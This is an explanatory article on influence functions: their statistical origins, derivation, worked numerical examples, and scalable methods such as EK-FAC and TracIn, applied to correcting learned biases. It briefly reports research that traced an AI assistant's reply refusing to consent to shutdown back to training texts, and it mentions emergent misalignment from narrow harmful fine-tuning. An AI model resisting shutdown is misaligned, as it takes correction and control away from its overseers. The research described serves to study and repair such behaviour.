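# Influence functions for correcting learned biases in trained models

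## Learned biases and the influence of single training examples

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find the observations that most affected a fitted line. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks to trace predictions back to the training data. Researchers have since used it to correct learned biases, which are unwanted regularities that a model learned from its training data.

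A small artificial task in *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) shows how such a bias arises. A language model must classify sentences as short or long, and every sentence starts with one of two marker words. One marker starts 90% of the short sentences, and the other starts 90% of the long ones. A model that ignores length and uses only the marker is right 90% of the time on this data, but it does no better than chance on new sentences whose markers are unrelated to their length.

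Length is the core attribute in this task, the feature that should decide the label. The marker is a spurious attribute because it correlates with the label in the training data but should not decide it. About 150 of the 1,500 training sentences had swapped markers. These are called bias-conflicting examples because their marker points to the wrong label, and they are the only sentences on which the marker rule and the length rule give different answers.

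### Loss, gradient and retraining

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. BERT, the model in the sentence task, has roughly 110 million of them. For each sentence it outputs probabilities for "short" and "long", and the loss measures how bad that output is. In classification, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training loss is the average over all training examples.

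The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a handful of examples, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Retraining means running this procedure again from the start, usually on altered data.

The training loss is an average over examples, so each example contributes its own gradient and pulls slightly on the parameters. In a batch of ten sentences from the marker task, about nine pull towards reliance on the marker and one pulls against it. All ten also pull towards reliance on length, but length is a less convenient cue than the marker, which is a single word in a fixed place. Han and Tsvetkov cut the short sentences to an average length of 15 and the long ones to an average of 25, with a standard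 deviation of 4, so the two classes overlap a little in length.

High accuracy on the training data doesn't rule out a learned bias. By the end of training, the ordinarily trained model in this task classified every training sentence correctly, including the swapped ones. A network with so many parameters can fit 150 exceptions individually and still rely on the marker to classify new sentences.

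### Three kinds of learned bias

Spurious attributes are the best-studied kind of learned bias. In real datasets, nobody plants these attributes, and they may go unnoticed for years. Han and Tsvetkov cite earlier work which found that models for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, rely heavily on telltale words. They suggest that gender and racial bias in toxic comment detectors could be treated as the same type of problem.

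A second kind of bias is an unequal error rate between groups of people. Koh and Liang deliberately created this bias in a model that predicted whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. They used the records of about 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, with 127 features per patient. The data included 24 children under the age of ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, leaving four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The resulting model misclassified many of the children in the test data. A group this small hardly affects overall accuracy, so the failure is visible only when someone counts the errors for children separately.

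Language models can also acquire unwanted behaviour, such as flattering the user or giving dangerous advice. Developers usually shape their behaviour by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts paired with desired responses. When the responses are harmful in one narrow field, such as bad medical advice, the model may become harmful in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In these cases, researchers can measure the probability the model assigns to a given response, although there may be no class label or pair of groups to compare.

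In each of these cases, whoever repairs the model wants to know which training examples taught it the bias, and what would happen if those examples counted less. To make this question precise, they first choose a target function, a differentiable quantity whose change they want to estimate. It may be a gap in error rates between two groups, or the likelihood of an unwanted reply. Most often it is the loss on a probing example, which is an example used to measure the effect of the training examples. The influence score of a training example is the estimated change in the target function per unit of training weight added to that example. When the target is a loss, the sign is conventionally flipped so that a positive score marks an example that helps reduce the loss.

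In the sentence task, the probing example could be a long sentence that opens with the marker typical of long sentences. Other long sentences in the training set should help the model classify it, whichever marker they have. If those with the same marker help clearly more than those with the other marker, the model is relying on the marker. Han and Tsvetkov found such a gap, and their method corrects the bias by shrinking it.

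### Leave-one-out retraining

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures the effect of a single training example. Researchers train the model on the full data and record its loss on the probing example, then remove one training example, retrain the model and record the loss again. The difference between the two losses is the effect of the removed example. Researchers judge influence functions by how closely they match this result.

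Leave-one-out retraining is slow because a dataset of *n* examples requires *n* + 1 training runs. One of the datasets in Koh and Liang's paper holds 55,000 images of handwritten digits, so at a minute per run, retraining would take 38 days. They checked their estimates by retraining a simple linear classifier, but only for the 500 images with the largest estimated influence. To limit the computation for a neural network, they tested only 100 images, used a tenth of the training data and a network of 2,616 parameters, and started each run from the already trained parameters. A single training run for a large language model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and nobody will repeat it to test the effect of one document.

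Even with unlimited computing power, leave-one-out retraining would only measure the effect of removing one example at a time. If a dataset holds two copies of the same harmful example, deleting either copy changes little because the other remains, so both look harmless although together they do damage. Learned biases tend to be spread across many examples in this way. In the marker task, about 1,350 sentences support the marker rule, and removing any one of them makes almost no difference. Leave-one-out effects can rank these small contributions, but a correction has to act on many of them at once.

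### From robust statistics to neural networks

The method for avoiding this repeated computation is older than modern machine learning. Statisticians had long used the jackknife, which omits each observation in turn, recomputes an estimate such as an average, and combines the results to judge how uncertain the estimate is. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel (1972) pointed out that omitting an observation is the same as giving it zero weight. He proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the others and taking the limit as the reduction approaches zero. A derivative computed from the original fit then replaces the repeated calculations.

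The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4, can illustrate how influence functions work. The derivative of a mean with respect to an observation's weight is the observation's distance from the mean, which is 6 for the 10. Each number has a weight of one fifth, so removing the 10 should lower the mean by about 6/5, to 2.8. The true mean of the other four numbers is 2.5. The estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size, but it is off because removing one of five numbers is a large change. Removing one example from a training set of 50,000 is a far smaller change.

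Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the same derivative to compare estimators. Robust statistics develops methods that stay reliable when some of the data are wrong, and Hampel's influence curve describes how much a small amount of contamination at any given value changes an estimator. A single extreme observation can move the mean arbitrarily far, but its effect on the median is bounded. The same curve can be used to compare observations by holding the estimator fixed.

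*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) turned that second use into a working tool. Cook's distance measures how far a regression's fitted coefficients move when one data point is deleted, relative to the coefficients' uncertainty. Cook showed that for linear regression the exact distance can be computed from the one full fit, without *n* further regressions. It combines how badly the line misses the point with how much leverage the point has over the line. In his example, a dataset on US employment from 1947 to 1962, the regression missed 1956 by the most relative to the expected error, but the most influential year was 1951, which Cook noted was the first full year of the Korean conflict. Neither the size of the miss nor the leverage alone would have singled out 1951. In neural networks too, the examples with the highest loss need not be the ones that most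 influenced the model.

Cook and Weisberg concluded in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* that a fitted model may reflect the oddities of a few cases more than the overall pattern. There was some disagreement about the right foundation for diagnosing such influence. Cook (1986) thought that Hampel's curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help" because it relies on the true distribution behind the data. The version used in machine learning avoids this concern because it takes the derivative with respect to the weights of the actual training examples, much as Jaeckel had done.

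For decades the method was limited to small problems. Koh and Liang cite an early study with 24 observations and 10 coefficients as typical. A neural network has no exact shortcut like Cook's, and the theory behind influence functions assumes a loss with a single minimum and well-behaved second derivatives, which deep networks lack. Koh and Liang made the calculation practical for models with many parameters and argued from experiments that the results remain useful where the assumptions fail. Their networks were modest, however. One was the 2,616-parameter digit classifier, and the other was a large image model in which they trained only the top layer, which amounts to fitting a linear classifier on fixed features. The 2017 experiments therefore could not show whether the estimates hold for large networks in which every layer is trained.

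### Diagnosing a bias and correcting it

In the hospital case, the influence scores worked well for diagnosing the bias. Koh and Liang first tried the usual method of inspecting the model's coefficients, but 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. They then picked a misclassified child from the test data and computed the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The child who had not returned to hospital helped the prediction, and the other three harmed it.

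This does not mean that those three should be deleted, because the model would then have only one child to learn from and might well err in the opposite direction. The sound remedy in this case is to restore the 20 missing children to the training set, but influence scores cannot identify examples that are not in it.

Diagnosing a fault sometimes leads directly to a repair. Koh and Liang also flipped the "spam" or "not spam" labels on a random tenth of 4,147 training emails, then simulated a reviewer who checks emails one by one and corrects wrong labels. They ordered the emails by self-influence, the influence score of a training example on its own loss. This order restored the classifier's accuracy after fewer checks than random order or ordering by highest loss. But the faults here were individual labels with known correct values, whereas the marker task has no wrong labels for a reviewer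 to correct.

An influence score describes only the effect of a tiny change in the weight of one example, whereas a correction may alter hundreds of examples together. Koh and Liang left open the question of how whole groups affect a model, because their estimate depends on the model not changing much.

Researchers have tried five kinds of correction. The first adds an influence term to the training loss, which penalises the model when training examples that share a spurious attribute with the probing example have more influence on that example than other training examples do. The second reweights or removes examples with harmful influence scores and retrains the model. The third applies the parameter shift that the influence function predicts, without retraining. The fourth relabels or rewrites harmful examples instead of removing them. The fifth, used for language models, finds the training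 text that makes an unwanted behaviour more likely, then filters it out or trains the model against it.

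## How the influence formula is derived

All of these corrections start from influence scores, whose formula comes from differentiating the condition that holds when training has reached a minimum. Koh and Liang sketch the derivation, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) sets it out step by step.

### Adding weight to one example

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ. With *n* training examples, the training loss is

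R(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Training finds θ₀, the parameters that minimise R. Now add a small weight ε to the loss of one example z. The best parameters then depend on ε:

θ(ε) minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε = 0 gives θ₀. Each example already has weight 1/n in the average, so ε = −1/n cancels the term for z, and θ(−1/n) is the model that leave-one-out retraining would produce. The other examples keep the weight 1/n instead of 1/(n − 1), but multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant doesn't change which parameters minimize it. Setting ε = +1/n adds a second copy of z. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) ask about the effect of adding text and point out that the formula is the same for removing it.

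The derivation first assumes that training has reached a minimum. The loss has no slope there, so its gradient, written ∇, is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero:

[∇²R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The symbol ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives, so the loss must be twice differentiable. At ε = 0 the second term in the brackets disappears, and ∇²R(θ₀) is the Hessian H, which describes the curvature of the training loss around the trained parameters. That leaves H dθ/dε = −∇L(z, θ₀).

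Solving for dθ/dε requires an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang assume a training loss shaped like a bowl, with positive curvature in every direction, which guarantees this. The assumption fails for a model such as y = (a + b)x. Raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data cannot determine how *a* and *b* should each respond to a new weight. Deep networks have many such flat directions, and researchers usually add damping, a small positive constant on the diagonal of H, to make the inversion possible. With an invertible Hessian, the result is

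dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

Extra weight on z moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss on z, which lowers that loss. The inverse Hessian makes the move larger in directions where the loss on the other examples rises slowly. Koh and Liang tested the effect of the inverse Hessian using logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative. Under the full formula, many of those 7s turned out to be harmful.

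Up to this point the derivative is exact. The approximation enters when someone uses it for a change of finite size, on the assumption that the change is small enough for a straight line to follow the curve θ(ε). For removal, ε = −1/n gives

θ(−1/n) − θ₀ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

### The target function and the sign of the score

A shift in millions of parameters is hard to interpret, so the last step carries it over to a target function f(θ). By the chain rule,

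df/dε = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

where the raised T marks a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For most targets this derivative is the influence score, and a positive score means that more weight on z raises f. When the target is the loss on a probing example z′, the flipped sign, which makes a positive score mark a helpful example, gives

score(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

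Removing z changes the loss on z′ by about score/n, so the loss rises if z was helpful and falls if it was harmful.

Papers differ on this sign. Koh and Liang define influence on a loss without flipping the sign, then add a minus sign when they list helpful examples. Sindlinger and colleagues flip it, as does *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), where a positive score means removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Anyone comparing lists of "most positive" examples from two papers has to check each paper's definition first.

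### A worked example with four points

An example is the model y = θx, with loss ½(θx − y)² and training data (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 5). The first three points lie on y = x, and (2, 5) raises the fitted slope above 1. The training loss is lowest at θ₀ = Σxy / Σx² = 16/10 = 1.6.

The gradient of the loss at a point is (θx − y)x, and its second derivative is x². The Hessian is therefore (1 + 4 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5, and the gradient for (2, 5) is (3.2 − 5) × 2 = −3.6. The formula gives dθ/dε = 3.6/2.5 = 1.44. Removing the point means setting ε = −1/4, so the predicted change in θ is −0.36. Retraining on the other three points gives θ = 1, an actual change of −0.6.

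The estimate has the right sign but is 40% too small. This model satisfies the assumptions about the minimum and the Hessian perfectly, so the whole gap comes from the size of the change. The exact solution is

θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε) / (2.5 + 4ε)

The denominator, which is the Hessian of the reweighted loss, shrinks from 2.5 to 1.5 as ε goes from 0 to −1/4, so the slope of the curve grows from 1.44 to 4. The influence formula uses the starting slope for the whole distance and therefore underestimates the effect of removing (2, 5). It overestimates the effect of adding a second copy, predicting a rise of 0.36 when retraining gives only about 0.26. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) describe the same pattern for groups of examples, where the formula tends to underestimate the effect of removal and overestimate the effect of addition.

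Leverage measures how much of the curvature a point supplies. In this model it is x²/Σx², which is 4/10 = 0.4 for (2, 5). It depends only on the input x and would be the same if the label were 2 instead of 5. Removing the point takes away 40% of the curvature and leaves a fraction 1 − 0.4, so the correct change is the estimate divided by that fraction:

−0.36 / (1 − 0.4) = −0.6

For linear regression with squared loss, this correction is exact. The leverages of all training points add up to the number of parameters, here 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1. When there are far more examples than parameters, the average leverage is close to zero and the correction hardly matters. It becomes important as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples.

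### Why the predicted loss has two errors

Suppose the probing example is a new observation at (1, 1). The trained model predicts 1.6 there, so the loss is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18 and its gradient is 0.6. The influence score of (2, 5) is 0.6 × (−3.6)/2.5 = −0.864, which marks it as harmful. Dividing the score's magnitude by four gives the predicted fall in loss from removing (2, 5), which is 0.216. The true fall is 0.18, because the retrained model fits the probing example perfectly. The formula overestimates the improvement even though it underestimates the change in θ.

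Leverage makes the predicted improvement too small. With the correct move of −0.6, the starting slope of 0.6 would give a fall of 0.36, which is 0.144 more than the formula predicts. The curvature of the target has the opposite effect. The loss on the probing example is a parabola that flattens out as θ approaches 1, but the formula uses a straight line with the starting slope, which drops 0.18 too far over a distance of 0.6. Correcting the predicted fall of 0.216 for both errors gives the actual fall, 0.216 + 0.144 − 0.18 = 0.18.

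Koh and colleagues prove a general version of this split. They compare the influence estimate with a Newton step, which fits a parabola to the training loss after removal and moves to the parabola's minimum. For squared loss, the Newton step gives the same result as retraining. The influence estimate differs from the Newton estimate by a term for the change in the Hessian and a term for the curvature of the target.

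A convex loss curves upwards, which always pushes the true loss above the linear prediction. If removal raises the loss on the probing example, the rise is larger than predicted, and in this model leverage makes it larger still. If removal lowers the loss, the errors from curvature and leverage oppose each other. This fits experiments by Koh and colleagues, in which influence underestimated the effect of removing a group except where removal reduced the test loss. A developer who removes harmful examples wants such a reduction, so the predicted improvement may be too large.

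### Self-influence and groups

Setting z′ = z in the score gives the formula for self-influence:

score(z, z) = ∇L(z, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

An example's self-influence cannot be negative when H has positive curvature in every direction, since more weight on an example always helps the model fit that example. In the four-point dataset, self-influence is 5.184 for (2, 5), 2.304 for (2, 2) and 0.144 for each copy of (1, 1). The formula predicts that removing (2, 5) raises the loss on that point by 5.184/4 = 1.296. The true rise is 2.88, and the estimate is too small because both errors lower it here.

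For this model, self-influence equals *n* times the squared error times the leverage, so it depends on the same two quantities as Cook's distance. The point (2, 2) lies exactly on the line through the clean points, but it has 16 times the self-influence of (1, 1) because it has more leverage and the outlier has pulled the fit away from it. A correct example can therefore have high self-influence, as a faulty one can.

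For a group of examples, the first-order estimate is the sum of the individual scores, divided by *n* for removal. On the probing example (1, 1), the four training points have scores of 0.144, 0.576, 0.144 and −0.864, which add up to zero because the gradients of all the training examples cancel out at the minimum. Summing scores also makes it easy to find the group of a given size with the largest predicted effect, which consists of the examples with the highest scores. Koh and colleagues note that when the target is the total loss on the removed examples, the individual scores no longer add up to the group's estimate, because the target changes with the group.

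Koh and colleagues tested the estimates with logistic regression on five datasets, including the hospital and spam data from the 2017 paper. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of related or influential examples, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group. The estimates were often far off in size, but their rank correlation with the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. Such a high correlation is not guaranteed, because they also constructed artificial data on which the estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs. Deep networks cause further problems for both the formula and the sum.

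Relabelling follows from the same addition. Replacing z with a new version z̃ means removing one and adding the other, and Koh and Liang give the estimated change as

(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z, θ₀) − ∇L(z̃, θ₀)]

Changing (2, 5) to (2, 2) gives a predicted change in θ of −0.36 − 0.24 = −0.6, which matches retraining exactly. The input stays the same, so the curvature does too, and no leverage correction is necessary in this model.

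### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, change one part of the removal formula. Where the ordinary version uses the Hessian of the full training loss, theirs uses the Hessian without the example in question:

θ(−1/n) − θ₀ ≈ (1/n) H₋z⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀), with H₋z = H − (1/n) ∇²L(z, θ₀)

In the four-point example, H₋z is 2.5 − 4/4 = 1.5, and the predicted change is −3.6/(4 × 1.5) = −0.6. This is the leverage correction. For all generalised linear models, including linear and logistic regression, it divides the ordinary estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. In logistic regression, the leverage also depends on the predicted probability p through a factor p(1 − p), so an example that the model classifies with great confidence has little leverage. The definition still applies to other models, but one example can change their curvature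 in many directions, so dividing by a single number is no longer enough.

The rescaling corrects the estimated parameters but does not change the curvature of the target. The table shows the effect on the probing example (1, 1).

| Method | Change in θ | Change in loss, using the starting slope | Change in loss, recomputed at the new θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.36 | −0.216 | −0.151 |
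| Rescaled influence function | −0.6 | −0.36 | −0.18 |
| Retraining | −0.6 | – | −0.18 |

When it uses the starting slope, the rescaled version predicts twice the true improvement and is less accurate than the ordinary formula, whose errors partly cancel. The rescaled version is exact only when the loss is recomputed at the new parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins recompute the loss in their main comparisons, although they found that this made little difference on their datasets.

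For groups, they add the rescaled estimates for single examples. The estimated increase in θ from removing both training copies of (1, 1) is 0.12 with ordinary influence and 0.133 with the rescaled version. Retraining without them raises θ by 0.15. The rescaled sum is still too low because each estimate accounts for the curvature lost with its own example but not with the other copy.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the methods on five image, text and audio tasks, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled estimates were mostly close to the results of retraining, while ordinary influence usually underestimated them. On a task of telling cats from dogs, ordinary influence even ranked the groups in the wrong order, while the rescaled version remained accurate. Rescaling would barely affect the ranking of examples if they all had similar leverage.

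Koh and colleagues observe that an example has high leverage when few others lie in the same direction, so ordinary influence is likely to understate the effect of rare examples the most. The four children in the hospital data are a plausible case. Rubinstein and Hopkins also planted a mislabelled copy of a test image in a training set of trucks and cars, and rescaled influence estimated the effect of removing the copy much more accurately than ordinary influence did. All of these experiments used logistic regression, mostly on features from a fixed pretrained network, so they leave the same gap as the 2017 experiments.

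### Target functions for different biases

Only ∇f changes with the bias under investigation, while the gradients of the training examples and the Hessian stay the same. For a spurious attribute, the target is usually the loss on one or more probing examples. Sindlinger and colleagues make the target more specific by using pairs of sentences that differ in one property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They subtract a training example's score on the wrong sentence from its score on the correct one, which largely cancels out whatever the two sentences share.

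For unequal treatment of groups, the target can be the gap between the groups' average losses. Average loss has a useful derivative, whereas an error rate does not, because it jumps when a prediction crosses the decision threshold. Suppose the probing example (1, 1) represents group A and (1, 3) represents group B. At θ = 1.6 their losses are 0.18 and 0.98, a gap of 0.8, and the derivative of the gap with respect to θ is −2. The formula predicts that removing (2, 5) widens the gap by 0.72, and retraining widens it by 1.2. Including (2, 5) in training therefore makes the prediction for group A worse but the gap between the groups smaller.

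For unwanted behaviour in a language model, the target needs to be built from text. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They collected 300 such questions with suitable replies and used the average log-likelihood of the replies as the target. A training example with a positive score should therefore make abstention more likely. One such example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response explaining that a fictional character's number cannot be provided. The same method works for a harmful behaviour, but the examples with positive scores are then the ones to remove or rewrite.

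A badly chosen target gives misleading scores even if the rest of the calculation is exact. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which using the ordinary loss on test examples as the target turned up training text about the query's general subject. Using a target built around the specific trait turned up the relevant text more directly.

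## How influence is computed in neural networks

An influence score is the product of two gradients with an inverse Hessian between them. The gradients are easy to obtain because training already computes them, but the Hessian of a model with *p* parameters has p² entries. In the four-point example, the Hessian is a single number. For BERT's 110 million parameters, it has about 12 quadrillion entries, which would take up 48 petabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it would take on the order of p³ operations. Practical methods avoid building the full Hessian, replace it with something much smaller, or leave it out.

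### Solving for one vector

The score doesn't require H⁻¹ itself, only its product with a vector. For a probing example z′, that product is

s = H⁻¹ ∇L(z′, θ₀)

which has only *p* entries. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the score of any training example z is the dot product of s with ∇L(z, θ₀). Koh and Liang therefore solved for s once per probing example and reused it for the whole training set.

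They relied on a shortcut for multiplying the Hessian by a vector v. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, and software can compute it for about the price of a gradient. An iterative solver can then approach H⁻¹v through a series of such products. One solver, conjugate gradients, searches for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, whose lowest point is t = H⁻¹v, but each step needs a pass over all the training data. Koh and Liang found a stochastic method, LiSSA, much faster. It starts from s₀ = v and repeats

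sⱼ = v + (I − H) sⱼ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix. At each step it substitutes the Hessian of one randomly drawn example for H.

The values settle only if the curvature is small enough, so users first multiply the Hessian by a small constant. In the four-point example, H is 2.5 and the gradient on the probing example (1, 1) is 0.6. With the full Hessian and a constant of 0.2, the curvature becomes 0.5 and the successive values are 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 and 1.125, approaching 1.2. Multiplying 1.2 by the same constant gives 0.24, which equals 0.6/2.5. The dot product of 0.24 with the gradient on (2, 5) is −0.864, the same score as before.

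Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each on a training set of 55,000 digit images, so they drew fewer examples than the set contains. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

Damping keeps such solvers stable. The inverse Hessian divides the gradient by the curvature h in each direction, so negative curvature gives the wrong sign. Damping adds a constant λ to the divisor, making it h + λ. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for their small digit network, which hadn't reached a minimum and had some negative curvature. Damping also shrinks the contribution of directions in which curvature is much smaller than λ, although the parameters move most easily in these directions. If λ is far larger than all the curvatures, the score is just the dot product of the two gradients divided by λ, and the Hessian has almost no effect.

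LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and it has to start again for every new target. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* that iterative solvers gave them no usable estimates in a practical amount of time.

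### EK-FAC and the step to large language models

Grosse and colleagues instead built an approximate Hessian that is simple enough to invert directly. They began with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats those outputs as a linear function of the parameters. This matrix has no negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible. Using this matrix also slightly changes what the influence score estimates, which matters when researchers test the score's accuracy.

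The matrix still has p² entries. EK-FAC first reduces it by treating the network's layers as independent, which leaves one block of curvature per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. The gradient for each weight is the product of one input and the gradient at one output. EK-FAC assumes that these two factors are independent, so it needs only a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix A of average products between inputs and a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix S of average products between output gradients. Their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S, approximates the block. Inverting this product requires inverting only A and S, which together have 17 million entries.

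The "E" in EK-FAC stands for "eigenvalue-corrected." An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction along which the matrix only stretches a vector, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. For a Hessian, the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. EK-FAC keeps the directions found from A and S but measures the curvature along each one again, using the actual gradients. Damping then adds λ to each eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in the layer.

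The gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens, the words or word pieces that the model processes. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if the tokens were independent, then used the complete sums for the eigenvalue correction. They computed influence only for the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and held fixed the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The stored matrices for the example layer need 5.25 times as much memory as its weights, and for their largest models they had to split the blocks further.

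This fitting happens once per model. Each target then requires only a few matrix multiplications. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experience, the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve results, so they used plain K-FAC and saved one pass over the data.

Once the Hessian is tractable, computing the training gradients takes the most compute. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried preselecting 10,000 texts that shared words with the query, but this misses influential texts with different wording. As an alternative, they computed each training gradient once and compared it with many queries. They compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, with little effect on the scores, and scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens.

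This approach made it possible to compute influence in language models with 52 billion parameters, while the largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning, including one about bishops in the American colonies. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence came from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Larger models therefore seem to be influenced by texts with a related theme, which a keyword filter would miss.

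Influence was also spread across many training sequences. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Deleting a handful of texts is therefore unlikely to remove a behaviour of this kind. The scores cover only pretraining, so they cannot explain why a fine-tuned assistant gave one reply rather than another.

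*Usable XAI* (2024) describes an implementation of the same method on open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Bao and colleagues extended it to trace a fine-tuned model's output back to its pretraining data, which requires an inverse Hessian for each of the two training stages.

### TracIn and the training trajectory

TracIn omits the Hessian and follows the loss during training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define the influence of z on z′ as the total fall in the loss on z′ during the steps that used z. A training step on z with step size η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θₜ), so the loss on z′ falls by about

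η ∇L(z′, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₜ)

Adding this up over every step would require replaying the whole training run. The practical version uses only a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. It assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints and keeps the step size constant. It requires computing one gradient per example at each checkpoint.

TracIn measures a different quantity from leave-one-out retraining. In the four-point example, suppose the checkpoints are at θ = 0.5 and the final value of 1.6. At θ = 0.5, the slope is still too low for the probing example (1, 1), and the outlier (2, 5) pulls it upwards, so the product of their gradients is (−0.5) × (−8) = 4. At θ = 1.6, the product is 0.6 × (−3.6) = −2.16. With equal step sizes, the sum over the two checkpoints is positive, so TracIn marks (2, 5) as helpful even though removing it lowers the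 final loss on the probing example.

Garima and colleagues prefer TracIn's measure of influence to leave-one-out retraining when the data contain near copies, because removing one example at a time can miss the copies' joint effect. This is an advantage for biases spread over many similar examples. But anyone who plans to delete examples and retrain needs to know how the deletion would change the final model, which TracIn does not estimate directly.

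TracIn scores also depend on which checkpoints are used. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one, because gradients become small once the loss flattens. In an image classifier, scores from an early checkpoint highlighted mislabelled deer and frogs, while those from a later one highlighted trucks. Many users nevertheless use only the last checkpoint to save computation, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024). This reduces TracIn to a single gradient product.

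### Gradient cosine and the problem of large gradients

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them. A mislabelled or unusual example often has a very long gradient, so it can rank near the top for almost every probing example. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) used ordinary influence functions to find the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images in an object recognition task. The same images recurred so often that the results contained only 4,869 different images out of a possible 50,000.

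RelatIF ranks training examples by how much each would change the loss on z′ for a fixed amount of change to the model. One version divides the influence score of z by the length of H⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀), the parameter shift that z causes. Another divides it by the square root of z's self-influence. In the same experiment, an average of 26,430 different images appeared in the top five under RelatIF. The model assigned their labels an average probability of 0.928, compared with 0.511 for the images chosen by ordinary influence, so RelatIF selected far fewer unusual examples.

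Gradient cosine applies the same idea without a Hessian:

cos(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ₀)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ₀) / (‖∇L(z′, θ₀)‖ ‖∇L(z, θ₀)‖)

The bars denote length, and the result lies between −1 and 1. Computing it requires only two gradients, so it is fast enough to use inside a training loss, as influence tuning does.

Normalising discards the size of the effect. In the four-point example, dividing by the square root of self-influence gives −0.38 for (2, 5) and +0.38 for the other three points. Because the model has only one parameter, the normalised scores can differ only in sign, and you can no longer tell from them that the outlier has by far the largest effect. A normalised score is therefore better for finding examples related to a particular prediction than for estimating the effect of removing an example. Barshan and colleagues make a similar distinction, since someone debugging a model may well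 want to see the high-loss examples that affect predictions in general.

### Random projection

Even with an approximation of the Hessian that is faster to compute, each gradient has *p* entries, one for every model parameter. Random projection shortens each gradient to *k* entries, perhaps a few thousand, by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. Dot products between the shortened gradients stay close to the originals on average, and the curvature matrix shrinks to k × k.

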